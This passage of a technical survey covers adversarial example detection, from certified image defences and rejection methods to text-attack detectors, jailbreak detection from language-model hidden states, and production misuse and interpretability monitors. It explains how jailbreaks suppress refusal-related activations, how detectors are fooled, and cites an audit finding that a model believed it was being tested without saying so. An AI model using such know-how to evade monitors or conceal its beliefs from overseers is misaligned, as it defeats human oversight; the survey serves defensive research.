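The factor of two also appears in certified defences, which come with a proof for each image that no attack within the budget can succeed. Tramèr found a certified classifier with 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and a certified detector with 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. In this comparison, an efficient detector performed almost exactly as the theorem would predict from the classifier's accuracy.

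### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the proof has to search for an image that the detector accepts. Checking every candidate is infeasible because a CIFAR-10 image has about $10^{2931}$ neighbours within 4/255, even if each colour value can take only whole steps. But the search can stop at the first accepted image, and gradient descent on the detector's score might find one quickly. If it did so reliably, the result would be a practical robust classifier. A designer whose detector has useful gradients could try building this classifier and then attack it as a further check on the claim. The search isn't guaranteed to succeed, however, so efficient detection could still be much easier than efficient classification.

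Tramèr doubts that slow robust classifiers are much easier to build than fast ones. The classifier constructed in the theorem needs no more training data than the detector did, and a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computation does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but far lower robust accuracy on new ones.

Later results complicate this argument. Wang et al. (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 by 4.58 percentage points, to 70.69%, using images from a diffusion model and no external datasets. Computation can therefore make up for some missing data during training. The classifier in the proof, however, does its extra computation after it receives the input. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial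 Attack Transferable?*, prove that a defence that computes more after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model. Their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and concerns generative tasks, so it doesn't settle the question for image classifiers, but it makes it harder to assume that slow inference can't help.

Detection can be faster than correct classification in some settings. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers decision trees in which an attacker has hidden a backdoor, an input that triggers a wrong answer. A defender can catch such inputs by rejecting any that end in an unusually deep branch, which takes much less time than learning the tree. In other settings, efficient detection may be impossible. Gluch et al. (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every learning task allows at least one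 of a watermark, a defence, or an attack that fools all efficient defenders with inputs indistinguishable from ordinary data. No efficient density model could recognise the inputs of such an attack. Neither result concerns small perturbations of a given image, so they show what is possible rather than what to expect on CIFAR-10.

The theorem also applies only to worst-case attackers. A detector can catch nearly every PGD example made by an attacker who ignores the detector, but this doesn't imply that a robust classifier exists, because the search in the proof might find an accepted image with the wrong label that PGD would never have produced. The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches either, where the attacker changes one block of pixels as much as they like, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

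### Classifiers trained to abstain

Instead of adding a detector, a designer can train the classifier to be unsure about altered images and then reject those on which its confidence is low. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, do this with a method known as CCAT. Half of each training batch consists of attacked images, and the attack looks for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the highest confidence. Instead of labelling these images with their true class alone, CCAT uses a mixture of the true label and a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes:

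$$\tilde y=\lambda\,\text{onehot}(y)+(1-\lambda)\tfrac1K,\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{10}.$$

With ten classes, the network is trained to assign each class a probability of 10% when a perturbation uses the whole budget. The target probability for the true class falls quickly as the perturbation grows, reaching 41% at a tenth of the budget. Stutz and colleagues reasoned that a network could extend low confidence to larger perturbations and other norms more sensibly than it could extend a confident answer.

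They tested CCAT with seven attacks, restarted some of them up to 50 times, and counted an image as lost if any attempt succeeded. The table gives robust error on CIFAR-10 when every network may reject 1% of the benign images it classifies correctly:

| Attack | CCAT | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.03 (used in training) | 68.4% | 59.9% | 43.5% |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.06 | 92.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |
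| $\ell_2$ 2 | 52.2% | 98.3% | 70.9% |
| $\ell_1$ 24 | 58.8% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| $\ell_0$ 10 | 23.0% | 72.3% | 36.9% |

CCAT does worse than adversarial training against the attack used to train both, but much better against attacks in the other norms. It misclassifies 10.1% of benign images before rejection, compared with 19.4% for adversarial training. The comparison with TRADES is unfair to CCAT, because the TRADES network has about ten times as many weights. In the same tests, the LID and Mahalanobis detectors had errors of 99.0% and 94.1% at the training budget.

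Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) tested CCAT with stronger attacks in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, CCAT had originally beaten adversarial training at the perturbation budget used in training, with an error of 39.1% against 48.3%. In the new tests, CCAT lost this advantage, with an error of 54.7% against 53.9% for adversarial training. They used only $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so they did not test CCAT's best results, which were in other norms.

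They also noticed that CCAT rejects images after trivial changes. For 99.3% of MNIST test images, some change of at most 0.02 to each pixel caused a rejection, although CCAT rejected fewer than 2% of unaltered images. CCAT is trained to behave this way. This matters wherever rejections cause problems, because an attacker who can't cause a wrong answer can still prevent the system from giving one at all. A self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, for example, may need a human to step in.

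The alternative that Chen and colleagues propose, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), is a practical version of the detector in the converse theorem. It runs ten steps of PGD on each incoming image and rejects the image if its label changes. These are the errors on CIFAR-10 when each system may reject 5% of the benign images it classifies correctly:

| System | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | $\ell_\infty$ 16/255 |
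|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, rejecting low confidence | 50.0% | 89.5% |
| TRADES, rejecting low confidence | 50.0% | 84.9% |
| CCAT | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| TRADES with CPR | 42.9% | 78.1% |

CPR gains about seven percentage points over rejection by confidence, and the theorem helps explain why it doesn't gain more. To get the full factor of two at 8/255, CPR would have to search within 4/255 of each image, but that would reject too many benign images. To stay within the 5% limit, Chen and colleagues search only within about 1.4/255. Even a perfect search of that size would make detection at 8/255 only as easy as classification at 6.6/255.

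Abstaining can therefore improve on adversarial training, but better adversarial training has improved results more. With rejection, CPR achieves 57.1% robust accuracy at 8/255, well below the 73.71% that the leading classifier on RobustBench achieves without rejecting any inputs. That classifier is much larger and was trained on far more data, and a designer could add CPR to it.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports much larger gains from a detector that looks for inconsistencies between layers. Under the paper's own adaptive attack, adding the detector raised one classifier's robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08% and another's from 6.84% to 77.44%. The second result is hard to believe, because nearly all of the robustness would have to come from the detector. The paper also approximates these figures with a formula that doesn't deduct for benign images the detector rejects, so the accuracies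 would probably be lower by Tramèr's measure.

The results in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026), which presents a certified detector, fit the theorem better. Adversarially training the underlying CIFAR-10 classifier improved detection without any change to the detector, and so did training it on images with added Gaussian noise.

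## Does the method carry over to text and language models?

Nearly all the detectors described so far protect image classifiers, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, only replace it, so PGD doesn't apply directly to text. A typical text attack ranks the words by how much the classifier's output changes when each is removed, then tries substitutes in that order until the label changes.

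Text also needs a different limit on the attacker. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) replace the perturbation budget with a list of constraints:

$$\mathcal F^*(x)=\mathcal F(x)\ne\mathcal F(x_{adv}),\qquad C_i(x,x_{adv})=1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the classifier, $\mathcal F^*$ gives the correct label, and $C_i$ equals 1 if the two texts are indistinguishable by the $i$-th constraint. One constraint might be that a separate network rates the two texts as nearly identical in meaning. The choice of constraints matters as much as the choice of $\varepsilon$ does for images. The TextFooler attack succeeded on 99% of the film reviews that one classifier had labelled correctly, while a version with stricter similarity limits succeeded on 11%.

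### Gaussian densities for text classifiers

Yoo and colleagues tested a likelihood-based detector on BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used text networks whose final representations have 768 coordinates. A plain Gaussian fit works badly there because some directions have a variance of only about $10^{-12}$. A text that differs from the class mean by 0.001 along such a direction gets a squared Mahalanobis distance of a million from that direction alone. Outliers in the training data also distort the fit. The detector deals with both problems:

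1. Compute the representations of 8,000 training texts.
2. Reduce them to 100 dimensions with kernel principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation after a nonlinear transformation.
3. For each class, find the subset of just over half the points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and fit a Gaussian to it. This method, the minimum covariance determinant, ignores points far from the main group.
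4. Reject a new text if its likelihood under the predicted class is too low.

The detector needs no adversarial examples. Yoo and colleagues compared it with a plain Gaussian, a test for rare words, and perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. They tested the methods on TextFooler, a stricter version of it, and two other word-swapping attacks: PWWS, which takes synonyms from a dictionary, and BAE, which uses a language model to suggest replacements. The table gives the share of adversarial texts against BERT that each method detected at a 10% false-positive rate.

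| Dataset and attack | Perplexity | Rare words | Plain Gaussian | Robust Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, TextFooler | 49% | 85% | 86% | 97% |
| IMDB film reviews, BAE | 27% | 62% | 82% | 94% |
| AG-News headlines, TextFooler | 76% | 82% | 78% | 96% |
| Yelp restaurant reviews, TextFooler | 40% | 85% | 41% | 98% |
| SST-2 film reviews, TextFooler | 32% | 61% | 33% | 66% |
| SST-2 film reviews, PWWS | 29% | 80% | 23% | 54% |
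| SST-2 film reviews, BAE | 22% | 35% | 33% | 48% |

The robust version had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset, attack and network. It also worked on attacks that misspell words, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93. It was much weaker on SST-2, where the median text has 16 words, compared with 161 words in IMDB. Yoo and colleagues suspect the short texts are the cause.

Perplexity catches far fewer attacks than the likelihood detector, so the detector responds to more than clumsy writing. It also responds to more than rare words, because the rare-word test gets much worse on BAE while the detector's performance barely changes. When Yoo and colleagues tested whether the detector could also flag failed attacks, meaning edited texts that kept their correct label, its AUC fell sharply for the two subtler attacks. The likelihood therefore seems to depend more on how close a text is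 to changing class than on whether someone has edited it, although some of the failed attacks were almost identical to the originals.

If so, an attacker should do better by moving well past the decision boundary. When the attacks on IMDB continued until the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong label, the detector's AUC fell by 3 to 6 points, to between 0.92 and 0.95. Pushing the confidence even higher evaded the detector, but made the texts less grammatical and less faithful to the original meaning.

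Text may give attackers less control over the representation than images do. If each word of a 16-word sentence has ten acceptable substitutes, there are only 12,000 ways to replace two words, far fewer than the number of small changes to an image. But Yoo and colleagues raised the classifier's confidence and never attacked the likelihood, so an attack on the complete system might be more effective while changing the text less.

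They also tried a small version of learned separation, training the classifier for five steps to be as uncertain as possible about 80 adversarial examples that the detector had already caught. This moves adversarial texts towards the decision boundary, whereas the method of Joe and colleagues moves them into a cluster of their own. The extra training recovered 1 to 2.5 points of AUC against the more confident attacks without reducing accuracy.

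The 10% false-positive rate is a serious limitation. In a test where only about one in ten reviews was adversarial, the reported scores imply that roughly four in ten flagged reviews were benign.

### Do jailbreak prompts form a cluster?

A language model writes an answer instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so it has no predicted class whose density a detector could use. The closest equivalent of an adversarial example is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse.

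An adversarial photograph starts as an ordinary photograph, but a jailbreak usually starts as a harmful request, so it already differs from most benign prompts in topic. It may also add a long story or an unusual format. A detector could use any of these differences to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts without detecting what makes the attack work.

The evidence for a single jailbreak cluster is weak. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted the hidden states (internal representations) of Llama-3.1-8B for seven families of jailbreak and several sets of benign prompts. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with benign prompts. Dang and colleagues caution that these three-dimensional plots can't show whether the families share a direction in the full space.

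Some jailbreaks may shift a model's activations in a shared direction without forming a cluster. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes that work across prompts or models mainly shift the activations away from the direction associated with refusal. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also reports consistent changes in attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different words. Jailbreaks could have either effect without ending up close together.

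### Do distance scores detect jailbreaks?

The best result for a simple density model comes from *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025). Its detector measures Mahalanobis distance in a middle layer of the vision-language model LLaVA. It was fitted to only 414 benign examples and detected jailbreaks from three datasets with an AUC of 0.994.

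However, the benign test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples, and all the jailbreaks came from other datasets, so a detector that recognised only the source of a prompt would also score well. The detector may have relied on this difference, since the same method had an AUC of 0.977 with representations from FLAVA, a separate model that the jailbreaks weren't targeting. Most of the separation was therefore visible without looking at how the attack affected LLaVA. The test also included only about 100 benign examples, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about one misclassified example.

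The paper itself identifies the underlying problem, which is that detectors trained only on benign data tend to confuse harmful intent with any change in the kind of input. Its solution is to fit a Gaussian to each of several benign and malicious datasets and score a prompt by

$$s(x)=\min_{d\,\in\,\text{benign}}D_d(x)\;-\;\min_{d\,\in\,\text{malicious}}D_d(x),$$

where $D_d$ is the Mahalanobis distance to dataset $d$ after a learned projection from thousands of dimensions to 256. A high score means that the prompt is closer to known malicious data than to known benign data. This approximates a likelihood ratio, so an unfamiliar but harmless prompt can get a low score if it is far from both. As with other ratios, the result depends on which malicious examples the defender collected.

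*TrajGuard* (2026) separately measures how far openly malicious prompts and jailbreaks are from benign prompts in four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. This comparison is useful because if both groups were equally far away, the distance would probably reflect the harmful topic rather than the jailbreak.

### Topic, style and trigger words

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors of harmful requests learn anything deeper than wording. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, rather than density models, and most of their malicious prompts were plain harmful requests. However, the same differences in style could affect a density score.

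The probes correctly classified at least 98% of new prompts from the datasets used in training, across Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95%. The probes also failed on other datasets. After training on one set of harmful questions, the probe for Llama-3.1-70B recognised 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench, two standard collections. A different threshold might have improved these figures, since they depend on the threshold as well as on how well the probe ranks the prompts.

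Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, the probe correctly labelled only 21% of these harmless requests as benign, compared with 96% after a language model paraphrased them. The probe had evidently learned to associate a style of request with harm. Alarming words also caused mistakes, with a false-positive rate of 40% to 80% on harmless questions from a test set called XSTest, such as how to kill (stop) a running Python process.

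These findings make high accuracy on a single dataset hard to interpret. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025) reports consistently detecting jailbreaks from the hidden states of two models, but it used only 240 prompts for one and 400 for the other, all from one collection.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its detector, MTK, records how a prompt's position relative to a set of benign reference prompts changes from layer to layer, and flags prompts whose path is unusual. On Llama2-7B, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Its average AUC over ten kinds of jailbreak was 0.94.

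The 2% figure is good evidence that MTK doesn't flag prompts just because they contain alarming words. The harmless prompts also came from a different dataset than the ordinary ones, so MTK doesn't simply flag every prompt from an unfamiliar source. But all the jailbreaks started from requests in AdvBench, and the defender may also use AdvBench for reference examples of harmful requests. Testing on jailbreaks built from another collection would show whether this overlap helped. Comparing jailbreaks with harmless prompts of the same length and format would also rule out length and format as explanations.

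Attackers who know about detectors of this kind can often evade them, as they can with image detectors.

### How far does the analogy with non-robust features go?

The definition of a non-robust feature applies to text classifiers almost unchanged, with allowed rewrites in place of allowed perturbations. For example, a classifier might rely on a word that happens to be common in positive reviews, even though replacing it with a synonym doesn't change the opinion.

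Applying the method to a language model first requires choosing a label. If the label is whether a request is harmful, activity along the refusal direction could count as a useful but non-robust feature, since it helps the model recognise harmful requests but a jailbreak can suppress it. The mismatch idea then has a counterpart, because some evidence of harm may remain elsewhere in the network. Zhang and colleagues found that the representations of jailbreaks tend to start near those of harmful requests in the early layers and move towards those of benign prompts in later layers. This resembles the image networks whose early layers still contained evidence of the true class after an attack.

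The analogy is weaker in other respects. Many jailbreaks aren't small perturbations, because they use role-play or other changes that a person can easily see. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) argues that jailbreak suffixes may contain meaningful features, but that doesn't show that those features help with ordinary tasks. Ilyas and colleagues showed this for images with their relabelling experiment, but nobody seems to have done an equivalent experiment with jailbreaks.

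### Monitors in use

Some monitoring that AI companies now use works quite differently from density estimation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That false-positive rate is a tenth of the one in the text-classifier tests, but the figures treat the stronger classifier's labels as correct, so they don't count misuse that both systems missed.

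Other monitors use the model's internal activity instead of its written self-assessment. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Unlike a density score, which indicates only that an activation is unusual, a description can suggest what the model is representing. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly require faithful descriptions.

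Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such tools are becoming more important because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
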